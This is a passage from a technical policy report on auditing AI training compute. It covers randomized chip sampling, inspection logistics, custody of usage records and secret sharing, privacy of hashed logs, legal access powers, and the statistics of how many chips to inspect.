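If 12,900 chips had taken part in a forbidden run, a random sample of 200 chips would include about 26 of them. If the auditor named the sample before the operator committed, the operator would need an innocent explanation for only those 26, perhaps a small permitted training run. An operator that has to commit first doesn't know which chips the auditor will check, so it must invent consistent explanations for all 12,900.

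Systems for auditing outsourced training use the same order. In the design by Xia and colleagues, the company doing the training seals its records and waits for an acknowledgement. The auditor then takes the next number from a public randomness beacon, which publishes unpredictable numbers on a fixed schedule, and uses it with the sealed records to determine the sample. *OVIG* (2026), another scheme for checking training, also combines the commitment with randomness that becomes public only later, such as the hash of a new blockchain block.

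Neither side can influence a draw like this, and anyone can repeat the calculation afterwards. This also lets the operator confirm that the auditor didn't pick certain chips to spy on a particular customer. The beacon number should come out once the inspectors are in the building, because the operator will learn the result as soon as they do.

The method fails if the operator can submit several commitments and keep the one it likes best, as Xia and colleagues acknowledge. With a sample of only 20 chips, about one draw in 16 would miss the forbidden run, so the operator could probably get such a draw within a few dozen attempts. The auditor should accept only the first commitment in each inspection.

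Part of the sample can target unusual records. Xia and colleagues take some of their sample from the training steps with the most unusual measurements and draw the rest evenly from the other steps. An inspector could likewise reserve 50 of the 200 places for chips with gaps in their logs. The random part still has to be large, because a careful cheater will avoid leaving unusual records.

Jin and colleagues warn that if the auditor starts checking during training, the audited company may notice when the checking hardware is active and learn something about how the auditor samples. They recommend collecting all the commitments before choosing what to check.

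### Making sure the chip is real

Inspectors have to check that the chips they are shown actually work. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a recent US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men sent servers to China illegally and showed inspectors non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection.

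Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check the escorts' credentials against a list submitted in advance, look for tampered labels, and test whether the equipment runs. They treat serial numbers as a first screening. Attestation by a powered-on chip is stronger evidence, since a replica has no valid key to sign with.

A genuine chip can pass that test even after an attacker has copied its key, so the inspectors also look for damage. Tamper-evident packaging would make the damage easier to see. Without it, inspectors would probably need X-ray images or a reference chip for comparison. Some attacks leave no marks. Researchers have extracted keys from other kinds of chips by measuring tiny changes in power consumption, and an attacker may be able to get in through a firmware flaw without touching the hardware. Physical inspection works best against crude attacks on many chips, because the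 operator has to hide the damage on every chip an inspector might pick.

### Notice and access

An operator may learn in advance that inspectors are coming, or which chips they will check. The auditor should hold back the list of chips to be checked until its inspectors can watch those chips.

Advance notice of a visit is less useful to a cheating operator if it doesn't say which chips will be inspected. Replacing all 12,900 chips from a forbidden run in two weeks would mean swapping about 920 a day, which a large crew might manage. Doing it in 24 hours would mean swapping one every seven seconds. Software can be changed much faster. An administrator can start reinstalling approved firmware or wiping disks across the site with one command, so even in an unannounced visit, an hour's delay at the gate gives too much warning. Only records that the operator can't alter, or has already committed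 to, protect against such changes.

Avellar and Grunewald would let the auditor choose between scheduled and unannounced inspections based on the risk and the operator's history. They also want the operator to supply an inventory and a map of the racks beforehand, which is hard to do for a surprise visit unless the auditor already has both on file.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty between states. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Under the treaty, states would update a register of chips, with serial numbers where available, at least every 90 days. The paper suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any large group of chips from an international airport within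 12 hours.

If a violation is suspected, the draft gives the host state 24 hours to open the site. Officials may watch the site in the meantime and search people and vehicles leaving it. The inspected state and the requesting state must both approve the inspectors, and each state can receive at most 20 such inspections a year. The draft also requires consensus on an executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites, which would make the 24-hour deadline much less useful.

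### Visiting the site or shipping the chips

Shavit would let the auditor either send inspectors to the chips or have the chips sent to a neutral inspection site. A visit makes sense when one building contains many of the selected chips, as on the example site. The chips can stay powered during a visit, so any records in ordinary memory survive. The inspectors may also notice unregistered servers or unexplained cables.

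The 200 chips would be in about 198 different servers. Each server has eight accelerators, so stopping all of these servers would idle nearly 1,600. If the inspectors released the servers steadily over a five-day week, the operator would lose about 4,000 chip-days, or 0.04 per cent of the site's capacity between inspections. If the servers were shipped away for ten days, it would lose about 16,000 chip-days. Each server weighs roughly 130 kg, so the shipment would weigh about 26 tonnes.

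Shipping servers out for inspection protects the operator's secrets better than inspecting them on site, because foreign inspectors never enter the data centre and the operator can take out the storage drives first. The accelerators' main memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so no model weights should remain in it. Any usage records kept in that memory would also be lost, so shipping is unsuitable for a system that stores them there. The two sides have to agree which other memories the operator may clear, since the log may share flash memory with passwords or network settings. Somebody the auditor trusts must also watch the servers being removed, or the operator could alter one before it is loaded onto the lorry.

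During a visit, the operator can escort the inspectors, cover equipment they don't need to see and have them leave their phones outside. The MIRI draft forbids inspectors from removing storage devices or data from a facility that carries out monitored training. Taken literally, the ban would cover usage logs. The inspectors could instead bring the hashes that the auditor holds, compare them with the chips' logs on site and leave with only the results.

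Avellar and Grunewald suggest sending individual chips instead of servers. An owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship a randomly chosen chip to, for example, a US embassy. This is mainly meant to show that the chip is still in the right country, since the short deadline makes it hard to bring one back from another country in time. The US export-control bureau could lend a replacement from a reserve stock to limit downtime.

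They expect little disruption because data centres already replace faulty chips. A study they cite found that about 0.45 per cent of the chips in a fleet of 1,056 A100s and H100s were replaced each year. At that rate, the example site would replace 450 chips a year. Requests for 200 chips every 90 days would add about 800 a year, nearly tripling the work. The method is therefore better suited to checking the location of a few chips than to fully auditing usage. A US embassy would also not count as neutral ground in a treaty with China.

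Video is cheaper but can't replace either method, because an auditor can't examine a chip closely for tampering over video. The auditor can make prerecorded or AI-generated video harder to use by directing an employee with a camera to a particular rack and asking them to hold up a code. Fixed cameras that film the racks and each other could also help with freezing the chips by monitoring them until inspectors arrive.

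### Equipment and dead chips

Inspectors need a device to read the logs and a known-good server for testing suspicious chips. The operator will worry that the reader copies more than it should, while the auditor can't trust a reader that the operator supplies. The inspectors could bring several identical readers and let the operator choose one for the inspection and another to take apart. Cankaya and colleagues solve a similar problem with an optical splitter, a passive component that gives the operator a copy of everything the auditor's device sends out, so the operator can confirm that only the agreed hashes leave the building.

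If a selected chip won't power on, the inspectors should first try it in the known good server, because the fault may be in the original server's power supply or connectors. If it still doesn't start, a technician may be able to read the flash on its board directly. The auditor can still check the signatures on the old records with the chip's public key. But a dead chip can't sign a fresh random number, so the auditor can't tell whether the flash holds the latest log or an old copy unless the auditor received a recent hash before the chip failed.

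If a processor fails, the records in its working memory are lost, and only a specialised laboratory could try to read its fuses. A log stored in flash is also unreadable if it was encrypted with a key that exists only inside the processor. Designers can keep the log usable by encrypting it so that the auditor can decrypt it.

Under the MIRI draft, broken chips count as working until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction, and nobody may destroy them without supervision.

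### MIRI's proposal for a permanent presence

Under Article VII of the MIRI draft, states would accept "continuous on-site verification of total chip usage", not just periodic visits, wherever they have more than the equivalent of 16 H100s in one group. The methods could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators might also have to declare their workloads and have some of them re-run. If none of this gave enough assurance, they would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors or other approved methods would be used to confirm that the chips stayed off.

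Scher and colleagues believe that current chips probably have security flaws that would let owners bypass remote monitoring. Until better technology exists, they think the likely choices are continuous on-site monitoring or shutting the chips down. They estimate that secure monitoring features would take two to five years to develop, plus time to build new chips or retrofit old ones.

The draft's limits on training make it more important to have inspectors permanently on site. The draft would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in the example. The whole example site could perform that many operations in under three hours, and 129 chips could do it in 90 days. An inspector who visited every 90 days could find evidence of a run afterwards but would have almost no chance of stopping it.

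Scher and colleagues cite two US precedents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and slaughterhouses can't operate without government inspectors on site. The International Atomic Energy Agency relies heavily on technology, with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals around the world. These examples show that companies can work under constant supervision. But in the two US examples, a government supervises domestic businesses, which is easier to accept than foreign inspectors in a data centre that handles military or commercial secrets. The draft would allow more automation and less physical access for foreigners at sensitive sites.

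Although resident inspectors can't see what a chip is computing by looking at it, they can make the logs and sensors more trustworthy by stopping the operator from opening servers, replacing flash or adding cables. Scher and Thiergart similarly say that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready.

### Comparing the three approaches

The table applies the three approaches to the example site. Staffing two posts around the clock takes about ten people, who would together work roughly 2,500 days a year.

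| | Continuous upload | Inspection every 90 days | Permanent presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of detection | Hours for a missing report or suspicious activity | Up to 90 days, plus time for analysis | Minutes to days, depending on the sensors |
| Resistance to tampering | Weak if the operator can defeat the chip's security | Good for sampled chips if attacks leave damage | Best, since inspectors and cameras can watch the hardware |
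| Confidentiality | Activity data leave the site | Data can stay on site, but inspectors may see the premises | Outsiders are always close to sensitive equipment |
| Cost | Low; records need 28 kilobits per second | About 200 inspector-days a year and some downtime | About 2,500 staff-days a year, plus cameras and sensors |
| Domestic regulation | Good, with occasional inspections | Good | Hard to justify except at the riskiest sites |
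| Treaty between rivals | Insufficient alone | Useful if the threshold is high and access is reliable | Strongest, if states accept the intrusion |

A domestic regulator could reasonably begin with uploaded records and inspect a small sample of chips, because a company risks prosecution if an inspector finds a modified chip. A treaty needs more physical checks, because rival states would have particular reason to worry about untrusted chip suppliers. Baker and colleagues count such suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on features built into the chips.

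### Sending hashes now and data later

Continuous upload and later inspection work better together. Cankaya and colleagues combine them for network traffic. The auditor receives hashes of the traffic immediately, while the operator keeps the readable data. As often as it likes, the auditor can later pick any hash and require the operator to put the matching data into a sealed checking environment. That environment repeats the computation and checks whether it followed the rules, without showing the auditor the data.

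The same arrangement would work for usage records if each chip uploaded only a daily hash, and the full logs and training transcripts stayed on site until the auditor asked for some of them.

This keeps detailed activity figures off the auditor's server and still reveals a missing record within a day. It also commits the operator to every record long before the auditor chooses what to check, so the operator could no longer use two weeks' notice to rewrite last month's records. Inspectors would have less data to collect and could spend their time on hardware.

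Detecting a violation would still take time. A forbidden training run can produce a complete series of valid hashes, and an auditor will discover it only by asking for the right data. Checking more often shortens the delay but takes more computing time. The operator can also claim to have lost the data. If somebody has tampered with a chip, its hashes commit the operator to false records.

The tools for checking are unfinished. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists "commit first, prove later" among the field's open problems. Hashing the usage records costs almost nothing, so most of the expense would come from keeping and re-running the training.

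Another limit of Cankaya and colleagues' network devices is that they work only if all traffic passes through them. The design therefore depends on somebody physically monitoring the site, and Cankaya and colleagues leave open how to do that. An employee who walked out with a disk or connected an unmonitored cable could take out a forbidden model without producing a hash.

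## Deciding who holds the records and who may read them

One party can hold the usage records while another reads them. The holder can lose the records, and the reader learns how an AI company runs its business. The small records fit on one disk, so several parties could each keep a copy. The much larger archive of weight snapshots has to stay with the operator, so the only decision left is who can have it opened.

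### The possible holders

| Holder | What it could alter or destroy | What it could leak | Who could compel it to hand data over | Who would distrust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Can delete anything, but can't forge signatures | Its own and its customers' secrets | Courts and regulators where it does business | The auditor |
| Cloud provider, if the developer rents its chips | Same as the operator | Its customers' activity | Its home government, sometimes even for data stored abroad | Customers who compete with it, and the auditor |
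| Chipmaker | Could sign false records if it controls the keys or firmware | Activity of all its customers | Its home government | Foreign governments |
| National regulator | Can delete or disclose selectively | Activity of every site it oversees | Courts, the legislature, perhaps intelligence agencies | Foreign operators and states |
| International body | Can delete, but several members would have to be fooled | Activity of sites in many countries | Few outsiders, if members grant it immunity | States with little influence over it |
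| Escrow agent | Can delete, but can't forge signatures | Whatever it can decrypt | Courts where it is based | Whichever side doesn't pay it |

Signatures and hash chains stop most holders from changing a record unnoticed, so the main danger is that a holder deletes records. The operator has the strongest motive to do this, so the auditor needs to hold at least the hashes.

A cloud provider has less reason to protect a customer that breaks the rules, though it may want to keep the customer's business. Customers also have reason to worry about a provider holding the records. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent chips to AI developers while building competing models, and detailed usage records would show them when a rival had started a large training run. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, a cloud company subject to US jurisdiction may also have to hand over customer data that it stores abroad.

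The chipmaker is the only party on the list that might be able to forge records as well as delete them. It is also the most likely holder at the moment, since NVIDIA manages the cloud service that receives Fleet Intelligence telemetry. NVIDIA writes the chips' firmware and checks their attestation, so an auditor that distrusted the company would have no independent source to check the records against. The company also uses the data itself, gathering anonymous information on faults across all installations to build models that predict failures. A Chinese chipmaker would meet similar distrust abroad, because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges companies to assist the intelligence services.

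A national regulator is the obvious holder of records kept under domestic rules, but it might use them for other purposes. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could centralise information and power. An international body would be harder for any one government to control. States can also agree by treaty to bar their courts and police from seizing its files, as many have done for the International Atomic Energy Agency. But its staff would come from member states, and some might pass information to their own governments.

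An escrow agent, an independent firm that keeps something on behalf of two parties, could hold the records. Software buyers already use escrow agents to hold source code in case the supplier goes bankrupt. Such a firm has little stake in what the chip records show, but one of the parties pays it, and it may fail or be bought.

No holder on this list is acceptable to everyone. Keeping copies in several places protects the records against deletion, and encryption can prevent most holders from reading them.

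### Splitting the key

In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the auditor holds only hashes, so it has nothing to examine if the operator deletes the readable data. To guard against this, the operator can give one encrypted copy of the small records to the regulator and another to an escrow agent. Neither should be able to decrypt its copy alone.

*Secret sharing* makes this possible. Suppose the key is the number 7. The operator picks a random slope, say 4, draws the line y = 7 + 4x and hands out three points on it:

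- the operator keeps (1, 11)
- the regulator gets (2, 15)
- the escrow agent gets (3, 19)

Any two holders can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One point alone is useless, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that hides the size of the key. They use curves instead of lines if more than two shares are to be required.

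The number of shares needed to rebuild the key affects both secrecy and reliability. Suppose that each year, each of the three parties has a 5 per cent chance of losing its share and a separate 5 per cent chance of letting a thief copy it.

| Shares needed | Chance that nobody can read the records | Chance that a thief can |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0.01% | 14% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 14% | 0.01% |

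Requiring any two of the three shares to read the records seems sensible for a domestic regulator. The operator can't block an investigation by withholding its share, and the regulator can't read anything without persuading another party. But the figures depend on the three parties failing independently, and a regulator may have a lot of influence over an escrow agent that it licenses. Rival states would probably insist that both of them consent to every reading. Either could then refuse, but refusing would be a reason for suspicion. Baker and colleagues similarly recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action when verification tools can also shut chips down.

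Anyone who sees the rebuilt key can copy it. Each day's records should therefore have a separate key, so that a copied key exposes only one day, and the parties should combine their shares only inside a machine that erases the key afterwards. The auditor should also decrypt the records from a few randomly chosen days every year. Otherwise an operator could deposit encrypted junk data, and nobody would notice until the records were needed.

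### A sealed checking environment

Split keys are not enough for model weights and training data, because the operator will not want the auditor to read these at all. Such data would go to a separate facility, the sealed checking environment that Cankaya and colleagues propose. They leave its design to future work, but it could operate like this:

1. The auditor sends in the hash that it wants to check, over an optical link that carries light in only one direction.
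2. The operator sends in the data behind the hash, along with the decryption keys, random seeds and settings needed to repeat the computation.
3. Both sides sign the program that will do the checking.
4. The auditor's computers and the operator's computers separately hash the data, repeat the computation and apply the rule.
5. If the two sets of computers agree, a short answer in a fixed format leaves the facility, such as pass or fail.
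6. Both sides confirm that the computers have erased the data.

The facility could be on the operator's premises and might need only a few racks, since it handles a small sample of the records and has no customers waiting for answers.

Neither side needs to trust the other's processors, because each side watches what the other's equipment sends. This is a considerable advantage, since Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey's conclusion that no single technique can assure a buyer that a chip is free of sabotage by a highly capable adversary. The operator sees the auditor's outgoing messages through an optical splitter. Each message then passes through the operator's own device, which resends it on a fixed schedule and so removes anything that the auditor's machine has encoded in the timing or in the light itself. A second splitter lets the auditor confirm that the operator's device hasn't changed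 the message. Cankaya and colleagues use this arrangement for the hashes that leave a data centre, and it would work equally well for the facility's answers.

A device sometimes needs random numbers, and whoever chooses them could hide a message in them. Cankaya and colleagues have each side commit to a number before either reveals its own. The device then combines the two, so neither side controls the result.

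The accelerators that repeat the computation are too complicated to inspect thoroughly. A simple way to limit the risk of sabotage is to give them the inputs but not the operator's claimed result. A much simpler computer holds that result and compares it with the accelerators' output. A sabotaged accelerator then can't just return the claimed result, because it never receives it.

The environment can still leak a little information. A deliberate crash sends one bit, so the two sides have to agree on how many crashes to tolerate. A carefully chosen query in the checking program is more dangerous, because a one-word answer can reveal a secret, such as whether the training data contain a particular military document. The operator therefore has to be able to reject a program, and someone has to settle the resulting dispute. According to Baker and colleagues, building small clusters that both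 sides can physically secure is one of the unsolved engineering challenges.

*Zero-knowledge proofs* might eventually replace the facility. They let an operator prove mathematically that a computation followed the rules without showing anyone the data. But generating a proof for one pass through a language model with 13 billion weights currently takes an accelerator more than ten minutes, while the pass itself takes a fraction of a second.

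### Guessing the data behind a hash

Testing guesses against a hash succeeds quickly if there are few possible inputs.

Cankaya and colleagues calculate the risk that an auditor could read chatbot answers from their hashes. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 200,000. If each hash covers one token in a predictable template, the auditor can compute every possible hash in advance and read every answer that leaves the site.

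Longer pieces of text are harder to guess. A specialised chip of the kind that Bitcoin miners use can compute 200 trillion hashes a second, or 5.2 × 10^20 in a month. A sequence of n tokens has 200,000^n possible values, so the longest sequence that the chip is certain to find in a month has

n = log(5.2 × 10^20) / log(200,000) ≈ 3.9 tokens

Even a thousand chips could recover only 4.5 random tokens in a month. But real text is far more predictable. If only about 1,000 tokens could plausibly follow each one, a single chip could recover almost seven tokens of ordinary text, or roughly five English words, in the same time.

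These are worst-case figures. Cankaya and colleagues expect a chip to be 10 to 100 times slower at hashing network messages, which are longer than the data that Bitcoin miners hash. They recommend sending at least ten tokens in each message, or computing one hash for a larger group of messages, such as 100 network frames. Ten tokens have about 10^30 plausible values, and one chip would take about 160 million years to hash them all.

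Today's messages also contain details such as timestamps, and an auditor who can't predict these can't guess correctly. But an operator might remove these details to save storage, and would then lose the protection.

Usage counters are even easier to guess than text, because the auditor already knows which chip made the record and when, so only the count is unknown. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP per second can do at most 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, and the mining chip could try every possible count in five hours. If the firmware rounds activity to the nearest half per cent, there are only 201 possible values.

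Hashing a whole day of rounded values together can still leave them guessable, because chips tend to follow routines. The 24 values have about 10^55 possible combinations, but if a thief can narrow each hour down to five likely levels, only about 6 × 10^16 remain, which the mining chip can try in five minutes. If the chip was idle all day, one guess is enough. The daily hashes on an auditor's server could therefore reveal much of a company's working pattern.

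A signature inside the hashed record would prevent this, because only the chip can compute it, but compact logs leave out individual signatures to save space. If the chip signs the bare record and sends the signature alongside the hash, a thief can also use the chip's public key to test guesses against the signature.

The chip can fix this by adding 16 random bytes to each record, hashing the result and signing that hash. The random bytes have 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, far too many to try. The operator stores them with the record and discloses them only when it has to open that record. Each record grows from 128 to 144 bytes, so a 64 KB memory holds 19 days of hourly records instead of 21.

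Each record needs its own random bytes. If the chip reused them, opening one record would expose all the others to guessing. Each log in the Merkle tree that the operator commits to at an inspection also needs its own random bytes. To prove that one chip's log belongs to the tree, the operator has to disclose the hash of the neighbouring log, which may belong to a chip the auditor never selected. If the operator loses a record's random bytes, the record is in effect lost, because nobody can check it against its hash.

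### Three levels of access

Most audits don't require anyone to read detailed records. A reasonable system would show the auditor totals first and give more detail only for a stated reason.

| Level | What the auditor learns | Trigger | Who has to approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Summary totals | Daily work of the whole site, number of active chips, number of missing records | None; the operator reports them routinely | Nobody |
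| 2. Per-chip records | Hourly activity of named chips on named dates | Random selection, a total that contradicts the operator's declarations, or too many missing records | A senior official who isn't running the case |
| 3. Full data | Only the checking environment's answer about weights, training transcripts or traffic | Random selection, or a contradiction that the per-chip records don't resolve | Enough key holders to open the data |

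Suppose the example site declares 7 million chip-days of work in an inspection interval, but its totals add up to 8.2 million. The extra 1.2 million chip-days are just enough for a forbidden run, so the auditor would ask for per-chip records to find out which chips did the extra work. Like random holds, random selection at the higher levels keeps the auditor's requests from revealing a suspicion.

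The auditor can check a total without seeing the counts behind it. *Pedersen commitments*, which can replace ordinary hashes here, combine a count a with a random number r as g^a × h^r, where g and h are fixed public values. Multiplying two of these gives

(g^a × h^r) × (g^b × h^s) = g^(a+b) × h^(r+s)

which is a commitment to the sum of the two counts. The auditor multiplies the signed commitments from all 100,000 chips. The operator discloses only the sum of the counts and the sum of the random numbers, and the auditor confirms that they match the product.

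Totals can still reveal individual records if the auditor may choose which chips each total covers. The total for 100,000 chips minus the total for 99,999 of them is the record of the remaining chip. The rules should therefore fix the groups of chips in advance, for example one group per building.

Every request above the first level should create a log entry with the reader's name, the chips and dates, the reason, the approver and the answer. Chaining the entries with hashes, as the chips do with their records, would reveal later deletions. The holders of the key shares should release them only after their software has written the entry, so that nobody can read the records before the request is logged. An official who asked for the records of all 100,000 chips, rather than a more usual 200, would stand out in the log. The operator should see the log too, but perhaps only after 90 days, because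 an immediate copy could warn it about an investigation.

Fleet Intelligence already has some access controls. According to the release notes in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence*, customers can restrict the keys their programs use to one of three access levels. Cloud providers and their tenants can each set up alerts that the other doesn't see. These controls separate customers and their staff from one another. An audit system would also need to limit and log what the company running the service can read.

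### Legal powers to read records

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind chatbots, to hand over technical documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The documentation must already state the computing resources used for training, for example in floating-point operations. The Commission could therefore probably request usage records to check the declared figure, if the provider had them. Under Article 92, it can also evaluate the model and request access to the source code. A provider that ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

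These powers apply to whoever provides the model. They don't appear to cover a data centre that only rents out chips, or a developer who trains a model in secret and never puts it on the EU market.

In return, Article 78 requires the authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, request only data that are strictly necessary, keep the data secure and delete them once they are no longer needed. An EU auditor that wanted to keep hashes for five years would have to explain why it still needed them. The Commission may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement guarantees adequate confidentiality, which a company might not expect when it hands over its records.

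A private auditor has no comparable powers unless a law or contract grants them. The UK's Companies Act 2006 offers a model. It gives a company's auditors the right to inspect its books at any time and to require its employees to explain them. Knowingly giving the auditors a misleading answer is a crime.

It is not yet clear who will see Fleet Intelligence data in a US export audit. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that neoclouds will have to provide the location information, whereas TechRadar says NVIDIA verifies the chips during BIS inspections. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* adds that NVIDIA doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

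If the neoclouds provide the information, they may also be able to choose what to include. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, customers can limit an inventory report to certain groups of machines before downloading it. A later version of the service can issue the report as a PDF signed with an NVIDIA certificate. The signature would reveal any editing of the PDF, but a correctly signed report could still leave out a whole building. BIS would need to specify the report's settings, or ask NVIDIA how many machines the customer has enrolled in total.

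BIS can already require companies to produce the transaction records that export rules make them keep, but it is uncertain whether chip telemetry counts as such a record. For now, access to telemetry seems to depend mainly on NVIDIA's commercial terms. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that cloud companies in Southeast Asia must enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official NVIDIA partners, which gives them preferred access to its chips.

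## Working out how many chips to inspect

An auditor looking for a large training run needs to check only some of the 100,000 accelerators on the example site. The run leaves evidence on the chips that take part, and the auditor only has to find one of them. The number of chips to check depends mostly on the share of the fleet that carries this evidence.

### The basic rule

Suppose a fraction q of the chips carries evidence. One random check misses it with probability 1 − q, and n checks all miss it with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance P of finding at least one such chip is therefore

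P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

and the number of checks needed to reach a chosen P is

n = log(1 − P) / log(1 − q)

A run of 10^26 FLOP spread over 90 days occupies about 12,900 chips, so q is 0.129. The auditor needs 22 checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding one of them, and 34 for 99 per cent. Five checks give a 50 per cent chance, which might be enough to deter a company that fears prosecution. If a smaller run used 1 per cent of the chips, the auditor would need 299 checks for a 95 per cent chance. When q is small, the number of checks needed for a 95 per cent chance is roughly 3 divided by q.

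Inspecting 200 chips, as in the earlier example, would reveal with 95 per cent probability any run that used at least 1.5 per cent of the site's chips. A run using 1.5 per cent of the chips for 90 days would perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly an eighth of the threshold.

The 95 per cent is the chance of catching an operator that has cheated. The chance that an operator with a clean result is innocent is a different figure, because it also depends on how suspicious the auditor was beforehand. If the auditor thought there was a 10 per cent chance of a forbidden run, a clean result from 22 checks lowers that to about 0.6 per cent. A starting estimate of 50 per cent would fall to about 5 per cent.

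The formula allows the same chip to come up twice. An auditor that always draws different chips can use the exact form. If K of the N chips carry evidence, then

P = 1 − (N−K)/N × (N−K−1)/(N−1) × … × (N−K−n+1)/(N−n+1)

Each fraction is the chance that the next check also misses, given that all the previous ones missed. The correction hardly matters on the example site, where the auditor still needs 22 checks for the 12,900 chips, and 298 instead of 299 for 1 per cent of the site. It matters more in a small fleet, because each clean check rules out a noticeable share of the places where evidence could be.

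### Why the share matters more than the size of the fleet

The table shows how many different chips an auditor has to check to have a 95 per cent chance of finding evidence that is on 1 per cent of all the chips.

| Chips in the fleet | Chips with evidence | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 258 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 294 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 298 |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 299 |

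Above about 10,000 chips, the number of checks needed barely changes, because each random check has a 1 in 100 chance of success however many chips there are.

This is true only if the run grows with the fleet. A rule with a fixed FLOP threshold concerns a run of fixed size, which makes up a smaller share of a larger fleet. The same 12,900 chips are 1.3 per cent of a fleet of a million, so the auditor would need 231 checks instead of 22.

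The next table starts from the number of checks. Its last column applies the result to the example site, assuming every chip in the run carries evidence.

| Clean checks | Share ruled out with 95% confidence | Chance of catching a 1% share | Chance of catching a 0.1% share | Run ruled out on the site over 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 63% | 10% | 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 300 | 0.99% | 95% | 26% | 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
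| 1,000 | 0.30% | 99.996% | 63% | 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | Almost 100% | 95% | 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | Almost 100% | 99.995% | 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP |

To rule out a share ten times smaller, the auditor needs about ten times as many checks. That soon becomes a lot of work if an inspector has to handle each chip, but not if a computer can do the checks. The same arithmetic applies to a sample of chatbot answers. Even if each zero-knowledge proof takes an accelerator a little over ten minutes, 100 accelerators could produce proofs for about 10,000 answers a day. If no proof failed that day, the auditor could rule out violations in more than 0.03 per cent of answers, whether the site had produced a million or a billion.

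### Shavit's formula

Shavit adds time and the chance that a chip has recorded nothing. The number of chips s to check at each inspection is

s = log(1 − p) / log(1 − H/(aTC) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m))) × T_m/T

Here p is the desired chance of detection, H the size of the run in FLOP, a the FLOP one chip can perform in a day, and C the number of chips the operator has. The run lasts T days, inspections are T_m days apart, and each chip saves f weight snapshots a day on average. The formula follows from the basic rule in six steps:

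1. The run takes H/a chip-days. Spread over T days, it occupies at least H/(aT) chips.
2. The chance that a randomly chosen chip took part is therefore H/(aTC).
3. Because the chips save snapshots at random moments, a chip has saved none after T_m days with probability e^(−f × T_m). It has saved at least one with probability 1 − e^(−f × T_m).
4. A check succeeds only if the chip took part and also saved a snapshot, so q is the product of the results of steps 2 and 3.
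5. All s checks at one inspection fail with probability (1 − q)^s. A run that lasts T days goes through T/T_m inspections, so it escapes them all with probability (1 − q)^(s × T/T_m).
6. Setting this equal to 1 − p and solving for s gives the formula.

With an average of one snapshot every ten days and 90 days between inspections, about one participating chip in 8,000 would have saved no snapshots. The formula then gives the same 22 checks as the basic rule. If inspections took place every 30 days instead, 5 per cent of participating chips would have saved no snapshots.

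Finding a participating chip doesn't always prove a violation, because a snapshot taken before the run reached H could have come from a permitted run that stopped there. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H, and counts only the snapshots from the second half. To be sure of catching runs of 10^26 FLOP, the auditor would have to set H at 5 × 10^25. If the second half takes 90 days, it occupies 6,430 chips, and the auditor needs 46 checks instead of 22. Usage records could offset some of this increase, since the operator would also have to explain the activity of all the other chips in the run.

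Slowing a run down barely improves the operator's chances of avoiding detection. If a threshold run takes 360 days, 22 checks at each of four inspections still have a 94.4 per cent chance of finding it, compared with 95.2 per cent for a 90-day run. Shavit finds that the chance of detection falls by less than 5 per cent even for runs 100 times longer. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection easier. If the whole site trains for 11.6 days, 31 per cent of the chips save no snapshot, but all the others hold evidence, so three checks are enough.

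### Recomputing one of Shavit's figures

Shavit applies the formula to several models with a = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP a day (an H100 at full speed), f = 0.1, T and T_m both 30 days, and p = 0.9. One is a projected larger version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 280 billion weights, which would take 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. For this model and an operator with 100,000 chips, Shavit gives 771 checks a year.

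The run takes about 114,600 chip-days, or 3,820 chips for 30 days, which is 3.82 per cent of the fleet. Multiplying by the 95 per cent chance of a snapshot gives q = 3.63 per cent. The formula then requires 62.3 checks every 30 days, or 758 a year.

The published figure of 771 comes from replacing log(1 − q) with −q, an approximation that works well for small shares. It always overstates the number of checks needed, here by less than 2 per cent. The error is larger when the run takes up more of the fleet. For a run the size of GPT-3 among 1,000 chips, Shavit gives 243 checks a year, while the formula without the approximation gives 229.

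Shavit also estimates how many inspectors it would take to watch every AI chip in the world. Shavit assumes ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and again a run of about 10^25 FLOP. This would require 232,000 checks a year, or 232 inspectors at 1,000 checks each. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

### Updating the estimate

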